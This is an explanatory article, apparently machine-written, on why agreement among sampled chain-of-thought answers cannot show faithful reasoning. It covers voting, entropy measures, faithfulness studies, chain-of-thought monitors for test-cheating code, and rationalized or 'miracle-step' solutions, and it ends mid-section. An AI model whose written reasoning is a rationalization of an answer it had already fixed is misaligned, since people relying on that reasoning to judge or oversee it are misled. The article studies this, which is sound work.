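# Detecting post-hoc rationalization in model reasoning when sampled answers agree

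## Sampled reasoning, agreeing answers and rationalization

Post-hoc rationalization in a large language model is reasoning text that justifies an answer it did not help determine. The model would have given the same answer without the written steps, although a reader naturally assumes the answer came from them. Developers and users often ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the reasoning is good. The answers can agree even if the reasoning in every sample is a rationalization, so detecting rationalization requires other tests.

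### Chain of thought and majority voting

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when the prompt includes a few examples with the intermediate steps written out. They called such steps a chain of thought, meaning the reasoning text a model writes before, or along with, its final answer. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when prompted for only the answer, but when prompted for steps it writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. Developers now also train models to write such reasoning before answering.

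Wei and colleagues described the chain as a window into the model's behavior, but said that fully accounting for the computations behind an answer remained an open question. They had some evidence that the chain helps produce the answer. When they had the model give its answer first and the chain afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no chain, so on those problems the steps had to come first to help. But this result is an average over a benchmark and doesn't show what happened in any one chain.

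A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token from its next-token probabilities. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Above zero, it picks at random, favoring likelier tokens, so repeated runs on one question give different reasoning and sometimes different answers. The reasoning and answer from one such run are together called a sampled chain.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variety into a method. They sample m chains, read off the answer aᵢ of each, and return the most common one:

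â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], for i = 1, …, m

The bracket equals 1 when chain i ends in the answer a, and 0 otherwise. Majority voting over 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The technique remains standard, and the 2026 textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 as typical.

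The method assumes that a complex problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, whereas incorrect reasoning tends to lead to different answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. One chain computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, which also gives 25, so it is reasonable to be more confident in that answer. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of chains agreeing with the selected answer correlates highly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence.

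Voting counts only the final answers, so a set of excellent derivations and a set of terrible ones produce the same winner if they end in the same answers. Even if valid reasoning leads to agreement, inferring valid reasoning from agreement requires the further assumption that little else produces agreement, which the mathematics of voting does not establish. If a model answers a question correctly more than half the time, a vote over enough independent samples will almost certainly return the correct answer. By the same law, the vote settles on a wrong answer whenever a wrong answer is the most probable one.

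Sampled chains can agree on a correct answer even when one contains bad reasoning. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two chains correctly conclude that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States. One bases this on populations of about 88,000 and 95,000, which Wang and colleagues note are not exactly right.

### Rationalization, unsound reasoning and wrong answers

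A wrong answer is the simplest defect in a sampled chain, and anyone with the correct answer can spot it. Unsound reasoning contains a false or unsupported step, and finding it takes a careful reader or a program that checks steps. Rationalization concerns how the model reached its answer. A reader may suspect it from the text, but confirming it takes evidence about what the model would have answered without that text.

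This relation between text and process is generally called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation approximates the process and so loses information. They also advise against evaluating faithfulness by human judgments of an explanation's quality, because such judgments measure plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts the definition of Oana-Maria Camburu, who also warns that a faithful explanation is not the same as a correct argument for the task, a distinction that matters especially in mathematics.

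A chain of reasoning can be a rationalization without being unsound, or unsound without being a rationalization. Suppose a model is asked whether √2 is rational and gives "irrational" with near certainty as soon as the question ends, because its training data repeat the fact so often. It may then write a flawless version of the classical proof that had no part in producing the answer. Now suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54, carries the 54 through to its last line and gives a total that is two too low. That chain is unsound, but it did produce the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, counts a chain as faithful if the model answers differently when asked for the answer alone, and concedes that a chain can pass this test while containing logical errors.

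A model samples its reasoning before its answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed.

Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning is not automatically unfaithful. A model might work through the right steps internally, arrive at an answer, and then write those same steps down, in which case the text would be accurate even though it did not influence the answer. Reasoning that does influence the answer can also be unfaithful, for instance if the choice of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports results consistent with this distinction between post-hoc and unfaithful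 reasoning. Unfaithfulness was more likely on questions where the model's prior belief was weak, while the answer mostly stayed the same with or without a chain where that belief was strong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also defines post-hoc reasoning separately from "spurious" chains, whose steps look coherent but lack a genuine causal connection to the question or the answer.

If a test uses only a model's outputs, failing it is good reason to suspect the model's reasoning, but passing it is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the visible reasoning fits the model's answers across controlled prompts. The paper treats this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation.

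### Valid or invalid reasoning, right or wrong answer

Leaving aside what caused the answer, the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer can combine in four ways. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) name all four in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. Their running example is a question about the profit on an item bought for \$40 and sold for \$55. The silent failure in the table is their own invented illustration, and the other rows are variations on it.

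| Reasoning | Answer | Name | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | Faithful success | 55 − 40 = 15, then answers \$15 |
| Invalid | Right | Silent failure | 55 − 40 = 10, adds a "\$5 adjustment", then answers \$15 |
| Valid | Wrong | Extraction failure | 55 − 40 = 15, then answers \$51 |
| Invalid | Wrong | Overt failure | 55 − 40 = 10, then answers \$10 |

A check of final answers groups the two rows that end in \$15 together. Other researchers call the silent failure a false positive solution, meaning a correct final answer reached through flawed written reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from a question about two pairs of magnets. The model misreads the first pair as attracting, when they repel each other, but still chooses the correct option.

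Extraction failures can also occur when all sampled answers agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with a reward for matching the majority of its own answers. On a chemistry problem, the model correctly calculates the mass of sucrose as 68.4 grams but then answers 0. On a mechanics problem, it derives the correct maximum speed and again answers 0. All of its samples agree on 0, so it receives the full reward.

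The name "faithful success" is too strong for what the grid measures, because a model that had effectively fixed \$15 before writing anything, and then wrote a flawless subtraction, would land in that cell. Each of the four cells can include both cases where the text helped determine the answer and cases where it didn't. Shukla and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Their score concerns agreement within the transcript, and they make no claim about the model's internal computation. The score is a proposal, and the July 2026 version of their paper reports no results for it.

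### Sixteen answers of \$15

A reader could sample the model that produced the chain with the \$5 adjustment again on the same question until there are sixteen chains, the number Shukla and colleagues plan to use. If all sixteen end in \$15, what can the reader conclude?

A model that gave \$15 only 83% of the time would produce sixteen in a row about once in twenty tries, so the true rate at this temperature is probably higher. The reader may also take \$15 to be more likely correct than an answer on which the samples had split, because Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated with accuracy on similar problems. One subtraction confirms that \$15 is correct here.

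The reader has learned very little about the reasoning, because very different sets of chains can produce the same tally of answers. Sixteen answers of \$15 could come from fifteen clean subtractions and one odd chain, from sixteen copies of the adjustment, or from sixteen chains that each get the subtraction wrong and make up the difference in their own way, such as with a refund or a rounding rule.

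The odd chain miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10 and includes an adjustment that the question doesn't mention. These faults show that the reasoning is unsound, but not that it is a rationalization, because the model could have produced the same text in at least two ways. It may have effectively settled on \$15 from the question alone, made the subtraction error, and then written whatever would bring the total back to \$15, in which case the answer shaped the reasoning. Or it may have made the error, added a \$5 charge because many word problems in its training data contain one, and reached the right total by luck, in which case the reasoning produced the answer.

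The \$5 adjustment favors the first history because it exactly matches the gap between the mistaken \$10 and the correct \$15. An unrelated charge would match that gap only by coincidence. This is a decent reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. Any clean subtractions raise the same doubt less visibly, since a model can fix \$15 in advance and then justify it correctly.

### Who relies on the reasoning

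Someone who only needs the profit on one sale can take the \$15 and ignore the reasoning. The distinction matters when a person uses the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting. Mehta similarly argues that people overseeing or debugging a model cannot identify how it fails from explanations that do not correspond to its behavior.

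Readers are also not very good at catching flawed reasoning when they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants a model's verdict on a moral scenario, with reasoning that was either clean or deliberately damaged. Agreement with the verdict correlated with trust in the system (0.82), and both were associated with less error detection. When a critical step had been removed, 39.4% of participants reported an error. That figure overstates how well they detected the flaw, since 15.5% reported an error in the clean chains. They were better at detecting contradictions, with 69% reporting an error. Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case because they have no answer key, and people checking arithmetic may do better. Still, a silent failure presents readers with a conclusion they already accept, and in this study agreement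 went with less scrutiny.

The distinction also matters in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the model's final answer and 0 if not. A process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. The \$5 adjustment and the clean subtraction earn the same outcome reward, so training makes both more likely. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this biases the training signal. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that one model trained with an outcome reward scored much lower on competition problems when its reasoning was checked as well as its answers.

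Some developers also use the majority vote itself as the reward, so they don't need an answer key. The sucrose answers of 0 came from this kind of training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists as a known failure that a model can lose the correct answer when the consensus is wrong. In the profit case the consensus is right, but the vote would still reward all sixteen chains equally, whatever reasoning they contain.

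Rewarding only the final answer can also produce models whose answers depend little on their written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 tasks. They measured this dependence by cutting the chain of thought short at each token and checking how much the answer's probability changed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models could solve many of the other tasks without written reasoning. Training without a chain of thought brought similar gains on the tasks where dependence ended up low, which supports this explanation. Adding a reward for dependence, and another for reasoning from which a second model could recover the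 answer, improved both properties without reducing accuracy.

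## Why answer entropy cannot show how an answer was reached

Answer entropy measures how spread out sampled answers are, based on how often each one occurs. It captures more than the share of the most common answer because it also depends on how the remaining answers are distributed. But like a majority vote, it does not use the reasoning behind the answers.

### Entropy and consensus

Let p(a) be the share of sampled chains that end in answer a. The entropy is

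H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

with the sum running over the different answers. If all sixteen chains end in \$15, the only term is 1 × log 1, and the entropy is 0. Fifteen answers of \$15 and one of \$10 give about 0.23 with natural logarithms (the unit is then the nat), and the single dissenting answer contributes 0.17 of that.

Shukla and colleagues rescale entropy into a normalized consensus, which is 1 when all answers agree:

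C = 1 − H(A) / log(max(2, k))

Here k is the number of answer classes, and the "max" avoids dividing by log 1 = 0 when there is only one class. The formula leaves open whether k includes classes that no sample produced. The choice affects the scores a good deal, as these splits of sixteen answers show:

| Split | H(A) in nats | C, with k = answers observed | C, with k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
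| 15–1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 14–2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 14–1–1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 8–8 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8–4–4 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

If k counts only observed answers, a more scattered set of answers can get a higher consensus score, C. Going from 14–2 to 14–1–1 raises the entropy, but it also raises the divisor from log 2 to log 3, and C rises from 0.46 to 0.58. C also rises from 8–8 to 8–4–4. Fixing k in advance, for instance at the number of samples or the number of options in a multiple-choice question, prevents this and still gives unanimous answers a score of 1.

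### Grouping answers by meaning

Sentences are harder to compare than numbers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" name the same capital of France, but a count of exact wordings would treat them as different answers. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sample ten answers to a question and pass pairs of them to an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and apply the entropy formula to the groups. A simpler variant uses each group's share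 of the samples instead of the probabilities and performs about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing). Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. For a question about the launch of a television service, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a disagreement that probably didn't matter.

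Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one run and a different one on the next. They state that the method does not address models that are consistently wrong because of their training data or that make systematic reasoning errors.

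A developer could apply the same procedure to whole chains instead of answers, but the entropy could then be high even when every chain is sound and reaches the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that equivalence is natural for a sentence with one claim and harder to apply to a passage whose claims agree only in part. Suppose one chain subtracts 40 from 55 and another counts up from 40 to 55. Both are sound and end in \$15, but neither contains every claim in the other, so a strict test would put them in separate groups. Sixteen sound chains that all differ in this way would have an entropy of log 16, or 2.77 nats, the highest possible for sixteen samples. When Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to biographies, they avoided this problem by splitting each text into single claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to those questions.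 That measures how certain the model is about each claim, but doesn't show whether the claims led to a conclusion.

Zero entropy is common, at least on easy questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that in most of its sampled conditions for short factual questions, all the answers fall into a single group. Semantic entropy then has no variation to measure.

### What the answer distribution leaves out

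For a fixed question, write R for the reasoning text and A for the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over every text the model might write first:

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) P(a | r)

Each term multiplies the chance of writing the text r by the chance of then giving the answer a. The chain rule for entropy shows exactly what the sum discards:

H(R,A) = H(A) + H(R|A)

The left side is the total variety in the sampled chains. H(A) is the variety in their answers, and H(R|A) is the average variety in the reasoning among chains that share an answer. Knowing H(A) places no constraint on H(R|A). The three sets of sixteen chains from the profit example make this concrete, if chains that make the same claims count as identical:

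| Sixteen chains, all ending in \$15 | H(A) | H(R given A) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen copies of the \$5 adjustment | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen clean subtractions and one adjustment | 0 | 0.23 |
| Sixteen different faulty derivations | 0 | 2.77 |

Answer entropy does not capture any of these differences. H(R|A) does differ between the sets, but a low value doesn't mean the reasoning is good, since the set with the lowest value consists of sixteen copies of the same bad argument. Shukla and colleagues hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that comparing the reasoning among chains with the same answer will catch rationalizations that answer entropy misses.

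Using entropy to select training data has the same weakness as using the majority vote as a reward. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes a method that builds training examples from questions without an answer key. The method samples several chains per question, accepts an example when semantic entropy is low, and keeps the majority answer with one of the chains that led to it, even though that chain could be faulty.

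Answer entropy also limits what anyone can learn by studying the reasoning and the answers together. Mutual information measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(R;A) = H(A) − H(A|R)

Conditional entropy is never negative, so the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, I(R;A), can be at most H(A). When the sampled answers are unanimous, H(A) is 0, so the mutual information in the sample is also 0. No statistical method can find an association between the reasoning and an answer that never changes.

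This result doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. One model might always subtract correctly and copy the result into its answer. Another might answer \$15 whatever reasoning it had written. Both would produce sixteen pairs with zero mutual information, although the first would have answered \$10 if its subtraction had come out as 10. To tell them apart, someone has to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

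When the answers do vary, a positive I(R;A) is still ambiguous. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, which are models that read a chain of thought to predict a property of the output, such as whether code cheats its tests. The paper proves that reading the chain can improve on reading the prompt alone only if the mutual information between chain and output is positive, but that positive mutual information does not guarantee an improvement. It also notes that mutual information can be positive when the chain is a post-hoc explanation of the output or contains excerpts of it. For example, a model might open some chains with "The profit is \$15" and others with "The profit is \$10", then write a justification to match. The text would predict the answer perfectly, so I(R;A) would equal H(A),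 even if no line after the first affected the answer.

### What sixteen samples leave open

Zero entropy in a sample also doesn't establish zero entropy in the model. If 16 samples all agree, the model could still give other answers up to 17% of the time, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the other answers were all the same, the model's true entropy would be about 0.46 nats, and the sample could have missed an association between reasoning and answer. Lowering the 17% bound to below 1% takes about 300 unanimous samples.

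Drawing more samples only improves the estimate of the answer distribution. Even if a model's true answer entropy were exactly 0, its reasoning could match any row of the last table.

Entropy also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero, repeated runs give essentially the same text, so entropy is 0 on every question, including those the model gets wrong. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and other researchers use 0.5 or 0.6. A low entropy is therefore specific to the settings used, and values from different studies are not directly comparable.

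### Errors that every sample repeats

Unanimous answers can be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and how well detectors catch these errors. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

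One study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but entropy can't flag a growing share of those that remained.

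Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.73 |
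| Same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did similarly badly on self-consistent errors in the other models and on the trivia questions, with values between 0.36 and 0.54. But this collapse is partly built into the experiment. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so nearly all of them have an entropy close to 0. A detector that looks for high entropy can then at best tie a wrong answer with a right one, and it loses whenever the samples for a right answer happen to scatter. An AUROC of 0.5 or a little below is what the selection would produce by itself. (The match is not exact, because they computed semantic entropy from ten samples and not from the fifteen that they used to label the errors.)

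The other rows are more informative, since the selection did not use those detectors' scores directly. Their performance also fell, but by less. This is not very surprising for token probability, because a model usually assigns high probability to an answer it repeats every time. The probe's drop is harder to explain this way. The probe is a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations, using one set of questions for training and another for testing. Self-consistent errors evidently resemble correct answers inside the model too, at least in the features this kind of classifier can detect.

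Semantic entropy also does poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that wasn't designed around answer agreement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it with five samples per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper's explanation is that models have absorbed the misconceptions and assert them confidently. The small number of samples may also account for some of the weakness.

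The best results on self-consistent errors came from using a second model. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. For their cross-model probe, they feed the first model's answer into the second model, train a separate probe on the second model's activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

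Some of that gain may come from consulting a model that knows more. When Tan and colleagues checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the best weighting put 85% on the larger model. The larger model scored 0.874 alone, and the combination scored 0.879. But even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, so greater knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

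The 9.6% overlap should not be taken as a general rate for pairs of models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) ran an exploratory check that included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict. The main study used harder questions, drawn from graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics, and far more samples, at 50 per case. On the science questions, one frontier model's samples agreed at a rate above 0.8 in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. The 48% figure is rough because members of a graduate course submitted the runs independently, without logging the exact model versions.

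All of these studies classify answers as right or wrong. The sixteen answers of \$15 would count as right, and a detector would lose points for flagging them, even if every chain contained the invented adjustment. The studies therefore show that agreement can accompany wrong answers, but none of them measures how often it accompanies right answers with bad reasoning. The cross-model probe has the same limit, because a second model can recognize \$15 as correct regardless of how the first model reached it.

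### Agreement in reasoning models

Tan and colleagues tested models that gave direct answers to factual questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, more directly tests models trained to reason at length. The study uses two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a long chain of thought from the same weights, so switching the reasoning on and off isolates its effect. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five mathematics and science benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of a problem's four wrong answers are identical, that chance is 0.5.

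Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The median increase across the comparisons was 0.13. A model that reasons also gets fewer problems wrong, so the two modes could have been failing on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors, and the increase appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Several of the comparisons are too small to be convincing alone, so the evidence is mainly that they all showed an increase.

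This makes agreement a slightly worse guide to correctness. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, agreement predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.81 with reasoning on and 0.87 with it off. Reasoning also made errors less common. Fewer than half the samples were correct on an average of 14% of problems with reasoning on, compared with 37% with it off. Users of a reasoning model therefore see fewer errors, but when the model is wrong, its samples are more likely to all agree. All eight models in the study have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is uncertain.

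### Entropy as a guide to correctness

Entropy is still a useful signal of whether an answer is right. Across the eight models, Althoubi found that entropy over the sampled answers predicted correctness with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. Someone who can check only fifty of a thousand answers would do well to start with those on which the samples disagreed.

A correct answer on a multiple-choice test can be poor evidence of how the model reached it. Althoubi models a test-taker that knows some answers and guesses uniformly on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on a four-option science test, so under these assumptions K is about 18% and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a detector that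 uses the output to tell correct answers from wrong ones can reach an AUROC of at most 0.735 here. The real limit may be lower, since a model with partial knowledge would not guess uniformly.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, found that entropy is also informative within a single chain. They had seven open-weight reasoning models solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and cut each chain wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" marked a new thought. The model then continued from each cut to a new final answer, and they computed the entropy of these answers. Average entropy was lower on problems the model had originally solved than on those it had failed, where the answer often changed from one cut to the next. Replacing the original answer with the most common of the new ones raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, or four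 problems in a 30-problem competition.

Continuations from later cuts share most of their text, so these answers are not independent samples, and some of their agreement comes from that overlap. The comparison is again between right and wrong answers, and Hammoud and colleagues did not grade the reasoning.

On solved problems, the answers often converged on the correct one after only a few cuts. Hammoud and colleagues interpret this as stable reasoning, and they may well be right. But a model that had effectively fixed its answer before writing anything would also give the same answer from every cut, so the entropy would be just as low.

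## Why samples agree on answers their reasoning does not support

All the sampled chains for a question come from the same model and prompt. If something in either favors an answer, it favors that answer in every chain, whether or not the written reasoning supports it.

### Routes to a shared answer

A model may have seen a question and its answer in training, and so be able to produce the answer without working through the steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tested for this by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For comparison, 64 random guesses at an AIME answer, which is an integer from 0 to 999, would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

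The rate was highest, at 83%, for problems where the model's full solution contained a "miracle step", a correct result that appears without a valid derivation, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. In one miracle step, the model tries two pairs of functions that fail, then writes down the correct pair without showing where it came from. Recall would explain this, but an answer's presence among 64 candidates doesn't show that the model had settled on it, and the paper describes the link to memorization as correlational. Having the answer also doesn't guarantee a good derivation. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) found that giving models the correct answer did not consistently improve their scores on tests of step-by-step reasoning.

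Some chains state the answer immediately and explain it afterwards. Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?*, call this blurting, and count it whenever the final answer appears in the first ten tokens. They sampled two older models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2 70B, until one answer had come up about a dozen times. When that answer was correct, the share of its chains that were blurted was 12% to 16% on GSM8K, 38% to 54% on AQUA-RAT (a multiple-choice mathematics test), and nearly half on SST2 (where the model only labels a text's sentiment as positive or negative). An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it, so these are fairly clear cases of rationalization. A model can also settle on an answer before explaining it but state it later, which takes other tests to detect.

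Agreement did not show which answers had little reasoning behind them. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted arithmetic samples by length, up to 100 tokens. The most common answer was about equally dominant among short and long samples, but it was correct much more often among the long ones.

A cue in the prompt can make samples agree, as recall can. Suppose the question about the \$40 item adds "my accountant says it's \$20". Every chain starts from a prompt containing that remark, so a model that defers to it could write sixteen justifications of \$20, none of which would be an independent check on the accountant's answer.

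A misconception comes from the training data rather than the prompt. A model that had picked up the idea that heavy objects fall faster would predict across samples that the heavier of two balls lands first in a vacuum. Its reasoning would be unsound but not necessarily a rationalization, because the false premise it states may well have led to the answer.

Samples also agree more easily when there are few possible answers. If a model flipped a coin on a yes-or-no question, the more common answer would still take about 60% of sixteen samples on average. Unanimity would occur only about once in 33,000 sets of samples, so it requires some lean toward one option. But a small answer set also lets good and bad arguments lead to the same answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down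 when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" but argued from the amplitude. The answer was right because the mute's added mass lowers the resonance frequency too.

Finally, errors can cancel. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. But if a faulty derivation had a one-in-ten chance of reaching \$15, sixteen independent ones would all reach it only about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. When chains make different mistakes and still agree, a shared cause, such as a recalled answer, is more likely than cancellation. If all sixteen make the same two mistakes, cancellation remains plausible because their agreement requires only one coincidence.

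### Why more samples do not help

Sampled chains are independent only given a fixed model and prompt. The influences just described are in that model and prompt, so drawing more chains doesn't average them out.

Take an invented case. On some question, a model recalls the answer 42 in 70% of its chains and writes reasoning to fit. In the other 30% it works the problem out and gets 42 half the time. The total probability of 42 is

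0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

A second model always works the problem out and gets 42 in 85% of its chains. With enough samples, a vote returns 42 almost every time for both models. Ten thousand samples would estimate the 85% rate very precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

### Unanimity as evidence of rationalization

Unanimity can even make rationalization more likely. The inputs to this calculation are all invented. Suppose that on 10% of questions a model rationalizes, and gives its favored answer with probability 0.95 in each sample. On the other 90% it derives the answer, and because a derivation sometimes goes astray, it gives its usual answer with probability 0.90. The chances that sixteen samples all give that answer are

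0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.440 and 0.90¹⁶ ≈ 0.185

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a question with sixteen unanimous answers is a rationalized one is

(0.10 × 0.440) / (0.10 × 0.440 + 0.90 × 0.185) ≈ 0.21

Unanimity has doubled the suspicion, from 10% to 21%, although about four in five unanimous questions are still derived.

Each sample that gives the agreed answer multiplies the odds of rationalization by r/d, where r is the probability that a sample gives that answer when the model is rationalizing, and d is the probability when the model derives the answer through its reasoning. Unanimity therefore makes rationalization more likely if r is larger than d, less likely if r is smaller, and leaves the odds unchanged if the two are equal.

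| r (rationalized) | d (derived) | Unanimous samples | Probability of rationalization, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 16 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 16 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 16 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 64 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 64 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 on half, 0.81 on half | 16 | 10% |

With 64 samples, the same observation can correspond to 78% or 0.3%, depending on two numbers the observer doesn't know. In the last row, the derived questions still average 0.90, but half are easy and half are hard. The easy ones are unanimous so often that the extra suspicion disappears.

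Real questions vary in difficulty, so 21% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for any actual model. A derivation as simple as 55 − 40 probably succeeds nearly every time, which would make d very high. On long competition problems, a recalled answer may well be more consistent than a derived one. To measure r and d, we would first need to know which questions a model rationalizes, and that is what the vote was supposed to reveal.

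### False positive solutions in 2024 models

Someone has to read the solutions to find out how often correct answers come with bad reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions from models released in 2024, which were general-purpose Llama models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 to 72 billion). The problems were 100 from MATH (high-school competitions), all 90 from three years of AIME, and 100 from Omni-MATH (olympiad level).

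The annotators checked each solution step by step. They labelled one a false positive if it reached the correct answer but contained any of four kinds of error, illustrated here with examples from the paper:

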